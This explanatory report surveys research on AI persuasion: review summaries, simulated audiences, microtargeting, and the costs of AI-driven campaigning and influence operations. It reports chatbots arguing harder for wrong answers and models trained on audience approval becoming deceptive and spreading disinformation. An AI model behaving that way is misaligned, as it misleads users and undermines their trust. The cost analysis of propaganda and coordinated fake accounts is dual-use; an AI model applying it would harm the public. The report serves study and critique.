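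The researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, so the figure does not describe the effect of a typical summary. If only the summaries that turned a negative review positive affected buyers, and each raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all reviews would be well under one point at the rates in the first version. The effect could still matter a great deal to the people who bought a bad headset, even though no one intended to mislead them.

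Summaries that companies use in their shops may lean more consistently in one direction. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries systematically make reviews sound more positive than they are. The slides also report that this bias is strongest where buyers have the least reliable information, and that buyers rely on summaries more when there are few reviews. In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, adding AI summaries of hotel reviews raised the share of people who made a purchase. Some of the increase may have come from convenience, since people who had a summary spent less time on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels.

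A chatbot can also try to persuade a user who doubts its answer, without being asked. When the BCG employees questioned GPT-4's answers, it argued harder. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) adds that it did this even when the answer was wrong. Asking a chatbot to justify its answer is a common way to check it, but its justification can make a wrong answer sound more convincing.

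### Testing messages on simulated people

A campaign normally has to test each version of a message on people to find out which wording works best. It could instead describe a person to a language model, show the model a message and ask how that person would respond. Repeating this for many descriptions would let the campaign estimate each message's average effect within minutes.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's predictions with 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was no lower for studies that had not been published when the model was trained, so the accuracy did not come only from memorized results.

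Accuracy at that level would help a campaign choose between drafts. If it had ten messages whose true effects had a standard deviation of one percentage point, picking the best one would gain about 1.5 points over a random pick, on average, and picking the one with the highest predicted effect would gain about 1.3. But a correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects partly reflects the ability to tell strong interventions from weak ones. Telling ten similar drafts apart is harder, so the gain would probably be smaller than 1.3 points. The simulated readers also read every message to the end, which real voters do not.

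Framing is a particular problem for simulated audiences because models have their own framing effects, which can differ greatly from people's. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both a gain and a loss wording. In some runs, the models could first read up to four cards with details such as each option's cost or worst case. The framing gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

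| Model | Gap with no cards (points) | Gap with up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |

In an exploratory comparison, 198 students answered the same kinds of questions, and the gap was 19 points (95% interval 8 to 30) when they had opened no more than one card. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, and always saw the gains first. The large replications of the disease problem, which found gaps of about 30 points, are a better guide to how framing affects people. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about right and the other five models exaggerated the effect.

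The cards mostly reduced the gap, but most of their details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe option. The result therefore doesn't show that information removes framing effects in models. Small changes in wording also affected the gap. Without cards, a single model's gap varied by 7 to 50 points between the original sentences and two paraphrases with the same numbers and frame.

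Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They cite a 2026 study by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik that found gain and loss framing had little effect on such models. A campaign that uses a model to simulate its audience could therefore conclude that loss framing is very powerful or that it does nothing, depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand asked the models to choose for themselves, whereas a model used to predict survey results or simulate an audience is supposed to answer as other people would. A model could have strong biases of its own and still predict other people's choices well, just as a pollster can predict votes for a candidate she dislikes.

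But models may also base their answers on what researchers have written about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one test, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount alone could explain that preference, but the models still tended to favour Tenits.

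Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models a summary of one of three reviews of loss aversion and then offered them bets. The reviews estimated that losses count 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as much as gains, and the models' own loss aversion followed the estimate they had read, although the summaries described loss aversion as a bias. The instructions encouraged copying by telling the models to use only the information provided. Even so, the result suggests that a campaign testing a loss-framed leaflet on a simulated audience may get back the textbook claim that losses count more than gains, when trials of real leaflets have found little difference.

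Simulations that use AI in place of people may exaggerate the effects of nudges too. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tests leading models on a decision task adapted from one designed for people, and *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI agents reacted to small cues much more strongly than people did. When people let an AI agent shop for them, a seller could influence the purchase by nudging the agent, without the buyer ever seeing the nudge.

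### Training a model on an audience's approval

A developer can go further and train a model on the audience's reactions, so that it produces more of what the audience prefers. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models and simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and posts, and the researchers trained the models on the versions the simulated audience preferred.

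The models became more successful but less honest with training. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Lying spread without anyone setting out to reward it, because the training rewarded audience approval and the audience approved of some false claims.

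These results depend on the simulated audience, which may have been easier to deceive than real people or may have had different preferences. The simulated audience also could not discover that it had been misled, whereas real customers receive the product, and some return it, complain or warn others. If a company trained its model on repeat purchases instead of first sales, the training would reward deception less, at least about faults that buyers can discover for themselves.

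## Whether tailoring a message to the person makes it stronger

A model trained on an audience's approval learns what works on people in general. Personalisation, which political campaigns call microtargeting, fits a message to what the sender knows about each recipient. It can help only if people differ in what persuades them and the sender can identify those differences. It has helped in some advertising and campaign tests, but in most of the larger experiments with AI it has added little to the effect of a good message written for everyone.

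### What tailoring can use

Well-funded campaigns usually know a voter's age, gender, location, occupation, education and politics, and often whether the person has voted or donated before. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) write in *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* that consultancies and technology companies can add estimates of personality, views on specific issues and browsing history. Estimating personality doesn't require a questionnaire. In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a computer could judge people's personalities from 300 Facebook Likes more accurately than their spouses could.

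Chatbots are a newer source of personal information, because many people confide in them. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing professor Jake Teeny suggests that a chatbot could even prompt people to reveal information useful for targeting them. Teeny expects details of people's values and tastes to help more than demographics, but warns that overly personal messages can seem creepy.

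In theory, a message works better when it appeals to a motive the recipient already has. An advertisement for a puzzle game might promise intense action to an extravert and a quiet way to unwind to an introvert. In a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between this kind of matching and persuasion, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. A campaign needs to know how matched messages compare with one good message sent to everyone, and that is less clear.

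A sender can tailor messages in two ways. It can test several messages and show each group the one that worked best on similar people, or it can write a new message for each person, which language models have made cheap. With the second method, the writer has to guess what will persuade each person, because the new message hasn't been tested.

### When targeting pays

Suppose half of an audience is adventurous and half is cautious, and a campaign has tested two messages on both groups. The table shows how many points each message adds to support.

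| | Adventurous people | Cautious people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone gets message B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Each group gets its better message | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Perfect targeting gains one point over sending everyone message A. If the campaign has to guess who is cautious and is right 80% of the time, the average effect is 4.5 points, so half the gain is lost. At 60% accuracy there is no gain, and with random guesses the average falls to 3.75, which is worse than sending everyone message A.

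Now suppose people differ less. Message A moves adventurous people by 4.2 points and cautious people by 3.8, while message B moves them by 3.3 and 4.0. Perfect targeting now gains only 0.1 points, and the campaign must guess right about 82% of the time to gain anything. If its guesses were less accurate, the campaign could send everyone message A, but a model instructed to tailor every message could not.

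In 2022 Tappin and colleagues tested targeting based on measured responses, in a study described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people were given basic information about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or watched one of many video advertisements about the policy. The researchers used their answers to build a statistical model of which advertisements worked on whom. They then showed about 5,000 other people the best advertisement overall, a random one, one chosen for them using the model, or only the basic information.

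In a single-issue campaign, choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Targeting by more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The gain varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. The advertisements also had a modest effect to begin with. If the best one moves opinion by 2 points, a 70% improvement brings that to 3.4.

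Campaigns can also gain by finding a better advertisement for everyone. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences between the advertisements. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed the data from a study of personalised political advertisements and found that the differences between advertisements were much larger than the effect of personalisation.

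### Personality-matched advertising

Companies can target people more easily than political campaigns can, because companies see who buys, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three commercial campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, using a database of people who had taken a personality test. Liking "Stargate", for example, was typical of introverts.

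| Product and trait | People reached | Matched advertisement | Comparison advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 purchases per 100,000 people | 10 (mismatched) |
| Crossword app, openness to new experiences | 84,176 | 661 installs per 100,000 | 507 (mismatched) |
| Puzzle game, introversion | 534,250 | 374 installs per 100,000 | 324 (company's usual advertisement) |

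Matching made no difference to clicks on the beauty advertisements. It raised the odds of buying the products by 54%, but this was only about five more purchases for every 100,000 women reached. With the crossword app, the gain came from people low in openness, who prefer the familiar. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the matched advertisement (0.48% against 0.54%), though the difference could be due to chance.

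The beauty and crossword campaigns compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, so they do not show whether a matched advertisement works better than an ordinary one. The puzzle game campaign included an ordinary advertisement, but it had no extraverted audience, and the tailored wording may have appealed more to everyone. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that this general appeal was not the whole explanation.

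The main dispute is about who saw each advertisement. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond to it, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised this objection in 2018, and Matz and colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. Testing both advertisements on both audiences removes any general advantage of one advertisement or one audience, but it doesn't remove differences between the people within an audience who saw each advertisement. Among people low in openness, one crossword advertisement reached 18,210 users and the other 8,926, which suggests that delivery was uneven.

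*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (braunm, 2024) explains that the problem also affects platforms' own testing tools. The three campaigns are therefore weaker evidence that personality caused the difference in sales than that some advertisements sell more to some audiences.

### Advertisements written by AI

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals matched to people's traits for seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total. A typical prompt was one sentence asking for an iPhone advertisement suited to an outgoing person. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching by extraversion and openness worked fairly consistently, but matching by agreeableness did not work.

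In the most realistic study, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people using personality scores from six to nine months earlier. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was $5, which could be due to chance. Nobody had to pay for the trip or the sneakers. In another study, where each person saw only one version of an advertisement, versions matched to the person got better ratings but did not detectably change how much people said they would pay.

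In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked British participants to rate the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and the advertisement's lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points for real Facebook advertisements. The drop was 0.01 points for versions written by GPT-3, which could be chance, and 0.03 points for versions written by ChatGPT.

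Simchon and colleagues calculated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, and did not measure whether participants changed their political views. People's opinion of a message can be a poor guide to its effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

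### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people a side on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and the researchers measured participants' opinions before and after. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

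People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but either result could be due to chance.

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of GPT-4 having personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. After correction, the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, and the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.07).

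The data may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. GPT-4's writing was similar in style with and without the data, which is some reason to doubt that it helped. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not use the large number of facts that gives newer AI persuaders much of their advantage.

### Generic messages that do as well

Several larger experiments are exceptions to what Kellogg Insight describes as the common theme of research on AI personalisation, that individualised messages succeed. In one of them, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages on four issues for an experiment with 8,587 people. Some read a message tailored to one to nine of their own characteristics, such as age, education and politics. Others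 read a generic message, a message tailored to characteristics they did not have, or no persuasive message. The table shows effects on support in percentage points.

| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
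| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Generic and correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly in their average effect. The published P-value (0.226) implies a 95% interval for the effect of tailoring from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Wrongly tailored messages had half the effect of generic ones, and almost no effect on NATO. Each extra characteristic added an average of 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

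Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 misjudged what people with given characteristics believe. It may also have written for stereotypes, for example by treating all Democrats alike. More accurate personal data would not solve any of these problems. Tappin and colleagues had measured which advertisements worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a list of characteristics. This may be why only the targeting by Tappin and colleagues had a clear advantage.

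Hackenburg thought a longer conversation might give a model more room to use what it knew about a person. The levers study, which Hackenburg also led, tested this by using people's demographic details or initial opinions in the model's instructions, in further training and in predicting which replies would persuade. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note that tailoring had a small effect compared with model size, training and strategy. A model can already adapt to what a person says during a conversation, so information given in advance may add less. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailoring in single messages either.

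Tailoring donation appeals has had mixed results. In two studies reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one, and wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both.

Tests that use models in place of people can make personalisation look more effective than it is. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models did much better when they could see a client's full profile, but a judge model gave the scores. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which tests on simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people behaved no differently with personalised chatbots than with ordinary ones.

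### Targeting people who fear losses

A campaign could send loss-framed messages only to people who are especially loss averse, or frightening ones only to anxious people. The closest test of this is one of the small studies by Matz, Teeny and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote one appeal to exercise for people who focus on preventing bad outcomes and another for people who focus on achieving good ones. The 192 participants leaned towards the appeal that matched their own focus, by 0.12 SD for each standard deviation of difference in focus, but this could be chance (95% interval −0.03 to 0.27). The researchers wrote no advertisements tailored to neuroticism, the trait closest to anxiety, because they expected a calm message to appeal to anxious and calm people alike.

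A focus on prevention also differs from loss aversion, because someone can plan carefully to avoid trouble without being unusually loss averse. A direct test would measure each person's loss aversion with gambles, randomly assign gain-framed and loss-framed messages, and check whether the loss-framed messages worked better on people who were more loss averse.

Mrkva and colleagues' findings suggest that a campaign would gain more by targeting people who know little about the subject. Targeting the most worried people would probably gain little, since worry barely changed the effect of wording in the pandemic replication of the disease problem.

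A system might instead target people's passing moods. Simchon and colleagues cite a report that Facebook had technology to identify when teenagers felt "worthless" and "insecure", though the company apparently never offered it to advertisers. *Sensed but Not Told* examines persuasion by language models that adapt to users' physiological signals without telling them. Such a system could easily misread a person, because a fast heartbeat can come from excitement or exercise as well as fear.

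### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant with a memory can learn about someone from their conversations, without a survey or a database. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

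Repeated use, not personalisation, accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, with different effects in the memory and survey versions. The DeepMind team describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found that access to past chats made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more appealing. Neither result shows that a model with a memory is better at changing people's minds. During a pilot, the DeepMind team noticed the model making some conversations more emotional and changed its instructions to prevent this.

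*MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade the same person over several years. The system records what happened in earlier conversations, how trusting and receptive the person is, which strategies worked and what concessions came up. Such a system could measure what works on an individual instead of guessing from personality or age.

An AI system trying to learn which persuasion strategy works best on one person has little data to learn from. Suppose one strategy succeeds with that person 40% of the time and another 30%. The system would need about 350 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one attempt a day, that would take nearly two years, and the person's views could change in the meantime. The system could learn faster by pooling records from similar people, but it would then be targeting a group, as campaigns already do.

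## What AI changes in the cost of influence

Tailoring usually adds little to a good message, but an AI system that persuades no better than a person can still help a campaign if it costs less. A campaign pays to write messages, test versions of them, deliver them, hold conversations and get people's attention. AI has made writing and conversation very cheap, and it has made some kinds of testing cheaper. It has had little effect on the price of delivery, and there is no good evidence that it has made it easier to get people's attention.

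### Writing and testing messages

Propaganda was cheap to write even before AI. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used press reports about Russian propaganda firms, whose writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post cost about 44 cents to write. A language model could write one for at most 2.4 cents.

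Most propagandists would still want a person to check the model's drafts. Suppose a worker can check a draft in a fifth of the time it takes to write one, and half the drafts are usable. Each draft then costs about 9 cents of labour and 1 cent of computing, so a usable post costs about 20 cents. About 18 cents of that is labour, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce the total. Musser estimated that AI saves money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable, and that a highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%.

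An influence operation also needs convincing accounts and places to post, which can cost more than the writing. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, or about two and a half per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The team must have spent much of its time on other work, unless the count missed most of its comments.

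Cheap AI-generated text is useful for influence only if it persuades people, and by 2021 it was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write others on the same subjects. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

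| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better-edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each subject | 52.7% |

These effects are large partly because few people would have known much about the claims beforehand. In three surveys on more familiar policies, such as gun control and a carbon tax, a Stanford team led by Robb Willer found that AI and human messages had similarly small effects (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). These results all concern single messages, and newer models have since been more persuasive than people in conversation.

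The last row of the table shows that testing three articles and picking the best one raised agreement by about 6 points. Some of that gain was luck, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the winners using the same answers they reported. If each article had roughly 390 readers, picking the highest scorer of three equally good articles would add about 2 points by chance.

AI makes it easy to test how a persuasive system behaves. In the two days before the stealth experiment began, Velez and colleagues tested instructions for their chatbot by replaying the opening messages of real conversations. With the first draft, the chatbot brought up universal basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to argue for it, but in only 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. With the final version, it did so in 30% and 23% of 100 new conversations, respectively. Over eight weeks with real users, the rate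 was about 3.4%, so either the replayed messages offered unusually many chances to raise the topic or the test was a poor guide to real use.

Testing the effect on people is still expensive. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two versions can take about 39,000 people in each group. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one chatbot conversation with a recruit from the survey site Prolific at $2.39. At that price, the test would cost about $186,000, although asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed.

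### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied what happened when a Russian influence operation began using AI. The operation's site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from a few sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September it began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model that revealed its instructions, including one to take a cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

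After the site began using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the preceding months. It also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about guns and crime. Researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

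The study compares one site before and after a change, so something else, such as a larger budget, may have contributed to the increase. Cheaper writing probably doesn't explain it, since the old articles were copies and cost almost nothing to write. More likely, AI gave the site more stories to choose from, because it could translate Russian articles or give mainstream ones the desired slant. The model also scored stories for importance, which probably helped the operators choose among them.

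Wack and colleagues did not measure whether more articles brought more readers. The site's best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. It was one of about a dozen stories that the operation had carefully invented. The rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine.

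### Conversation, delivery and attention

AI has cut the cost of conversation more than any other cost of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour and ordinary crowd workers £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 with a canvasser and £2.80 with a crowd worker. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents for the computing in each chatbot conversation. Newer models write longer replies and may cost more, but their conversations would still cost less than human ones.

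AI makes conversations with voters cheaper, but voters still have to reply. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all campaigns a person writes the first text message and AI takes over only if the voter replies. AI therefore plays no part in getting the first reply, the stage where campaigns lose most people. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent AI-backed texts to more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9% (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026)).

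Companies that sell the technology report better results. One told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply. It also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. These figures would be consistent if the company counted only exchanges of ten or more texts as conversations, since it said that 10% to 20% of people who reply get that far.

AI could conceivably make people more willing to listen. Walsh also describes experiments by the Stanford researchers Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala. When participants believed AI had written an argument against their own view, they were more open to it and more willing to look for further information. But the participants were already reading the message. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and if AI leads them to send more, each text will probably get less attention.

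### Working out the cost of a changed mind

A simple formula combines these costs:

cost per changed mind = cost per contact ÷ (share who engage × share of those who change)

If a campaign sends 10,000 texts and 1.7% of people reply, the rate Tadepalli cites from one campaign in the midterms, it has 170 conversations. If a conversation has an effect of 10 percentage points, 17 people change their minds.

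Only the reply rate comes from a real campaign. The 10-point effect is an assumption, somewhat below the 13 points by which AI moved opinion in the contest with expert persuaders. Those 13 points were an average shift on a 0–100 scale, whereas the formula requires the share of people who switch sides. The table also assumes that every reply leads to a full conversation, although some people will reply only to ask the campaign to stop texting. It assumes that a text costs 3 cents to send and that the model costs 5 cents per conversation, and it leaves out the cost of staff, software and phone lists.

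| What changes | Changed minds | Total cost | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | $308.50 | $18.15 |
| The model is free | 17 | $300.00 | $17.65 |
| The reply rate falls to 0.9%, as in Wisconsin | 9 | $304.50 | $33.83 |
| The reply rate doubles to 3.4% | 34 | $317.00 | $9.32 |
| The effect is 5 points instead of 10 | 8.5 | $308.50 | $36.29 |
| People paid $20 an hour hold the conversations | 17 | $1,093.33 | $64.31 |

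Replacing paid staff with AI saves about 72%, but a campaign can do that only once. After that, sending the texts accounts for nearly all of the cost, so making the model free saves less than 3%. Doubling the reply rate cuts the cost almost in half.

Doubling the effect of each conversation would help as much as doubling the reply rate. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually matters more in practice because it varies more. Some content reaches a hundred times as many people as typical content, but hardly any message is a hundred times as persuasive as average.

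### Published estimates for chatbots and advertisements

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. A month later, the effect of each was about 5 points. In the second experiment, which covered three policies, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer chatbot. They then used the 5-point effect to estimate the cost of persuading one voter.

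| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Facebook's owner, Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, same method with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The team estimated that chatbots are a quarter to a half cheaper, the same saving that Simon cites when arguing that AI has not transformed campaigning. But this estimate depends on how the team adjusted effects measured in surveys to reflect real life. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain outside it. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements and made no reduction for chatbots.

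If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, the median answer, they would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. Chatbots would cost about $340 to $530 with the same reduction. That reduction may be too large for chatbots, because people who choose to talk to one probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end. But even with no reduction, chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 1% to 2% of their effect. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. The team used $50 per thousand views, a figure from campaign professionals, while data from Google suggested $2.70 to $8.10.

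Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could favour chatbots. When they compared transcripts, they also noticed that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. The study also counts people as "persuaded voters" if they come to support a policy, which is easier to achieve than changing their vote. However, the study used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and a model with twice the lasting effect would halve the chatbot's cost.

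The same study appears to be the source of a figure in a feature that Science published in August 2026. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, Yale researchers offered Facebook users a dollar to talk about politics with an AI, and only 73 of 8,000 did. Chen and colleagues report that 8,253 people saw their paid offer, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 wrote at least twice. Most of the others probably scrolled past the advertisement without considering it, so 73 in 8,000 is not the share of people who agree when asked.

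The low rate still limits how far the method can grow. The team estimates that if the paid offer reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, of whom 5,500 could be persuaded.

### Coordinated accounts

An influence operation can avoid paying for advertisements by running many accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes older "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts posted the same message word for word. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, but identical posts help investigators find the accounts. A model can reword the message for every account at almost no cost, and Goldstein and colleagues expect the varied posts to look more like the views of real people. *Full Spectrum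 Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, adds that AI may allow fake personas to respond to other users more convincingly.

The savings may mostly bring in more operators, without necessarily improving their operations. An investigator at the company Alethea told Axios that AI was lowering the cost of entry, so many more firms could sell influence operations (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The analytics company Graphika found that all nine influence operations it examined had increased their use of AI, often with poor results (NBC News, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*, 2025).

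Cost per changed mind may also be the wrong measure for these accounts. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make political content in India and people who counter propaganda in Taiwan. Those in Taiwan thought the operations they faced mainly aimed to make certain narratives look more common than they were. A post can contribute to that without persuading its readers. In both places, AI helped most with working across languages and formats and with avoiding detection.

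### Advertising measured by clicks and sales

Advertisers can measure results in sales instead of opinions. In the beauty campaign mentioned earlier, advertisements matched to personality brought 15 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 10 for mismatched ones. The campaign shows how much better-fitting wording might increase sales, but it predates current language models and so doesn't measure what AI achieves.

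If it cost $5 to reach a thousand people, matching would reduce the advertising cost per sale from $50 to about $33. Reaching three million people at that price would cost $15,000, so saving $500 on a copywriter would make little difference. Reaching 2,000 people would cost $10, so the copywriter would be almost the whole expense. AI therefore changes the economics of advertising most for small audiences, where writing a separate message used to cost more than it could earn.

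The trade publication CMOtech reports fundraising figures from a campaign that used AI. Nearly 71,000 AI-backed texts had a 2% response rate and brought in 115 contributions, about one for every 617 texts. Emails sent alongside the texts had a click-through rate of 6.04%, compared with an industry benchmark of 0.83%. The companies selling the service supplied these numbers, and the benchmark can't replace a control group because people on one campaign's list may have been keener than average. The field experiment on Trip.com, in which AI summaries of hotel reviews raised purchases, is better evidence that AI text can increase sales, although those customers were already shopping.

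### Platforms that already have an audience

A company whose chatbot people already use does not have to pay to reach them, just as a travel site does not have to pay to reach its own visitors. An estimated 121 million people a day used the leading chatbots in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. If such a company had its assistant argue for something during a relevant conversation, it would pay only for the model. At 5 cents per conversation and the same assumed 10-point effect, each changed mind would cost 50 cents instead of $18.15.

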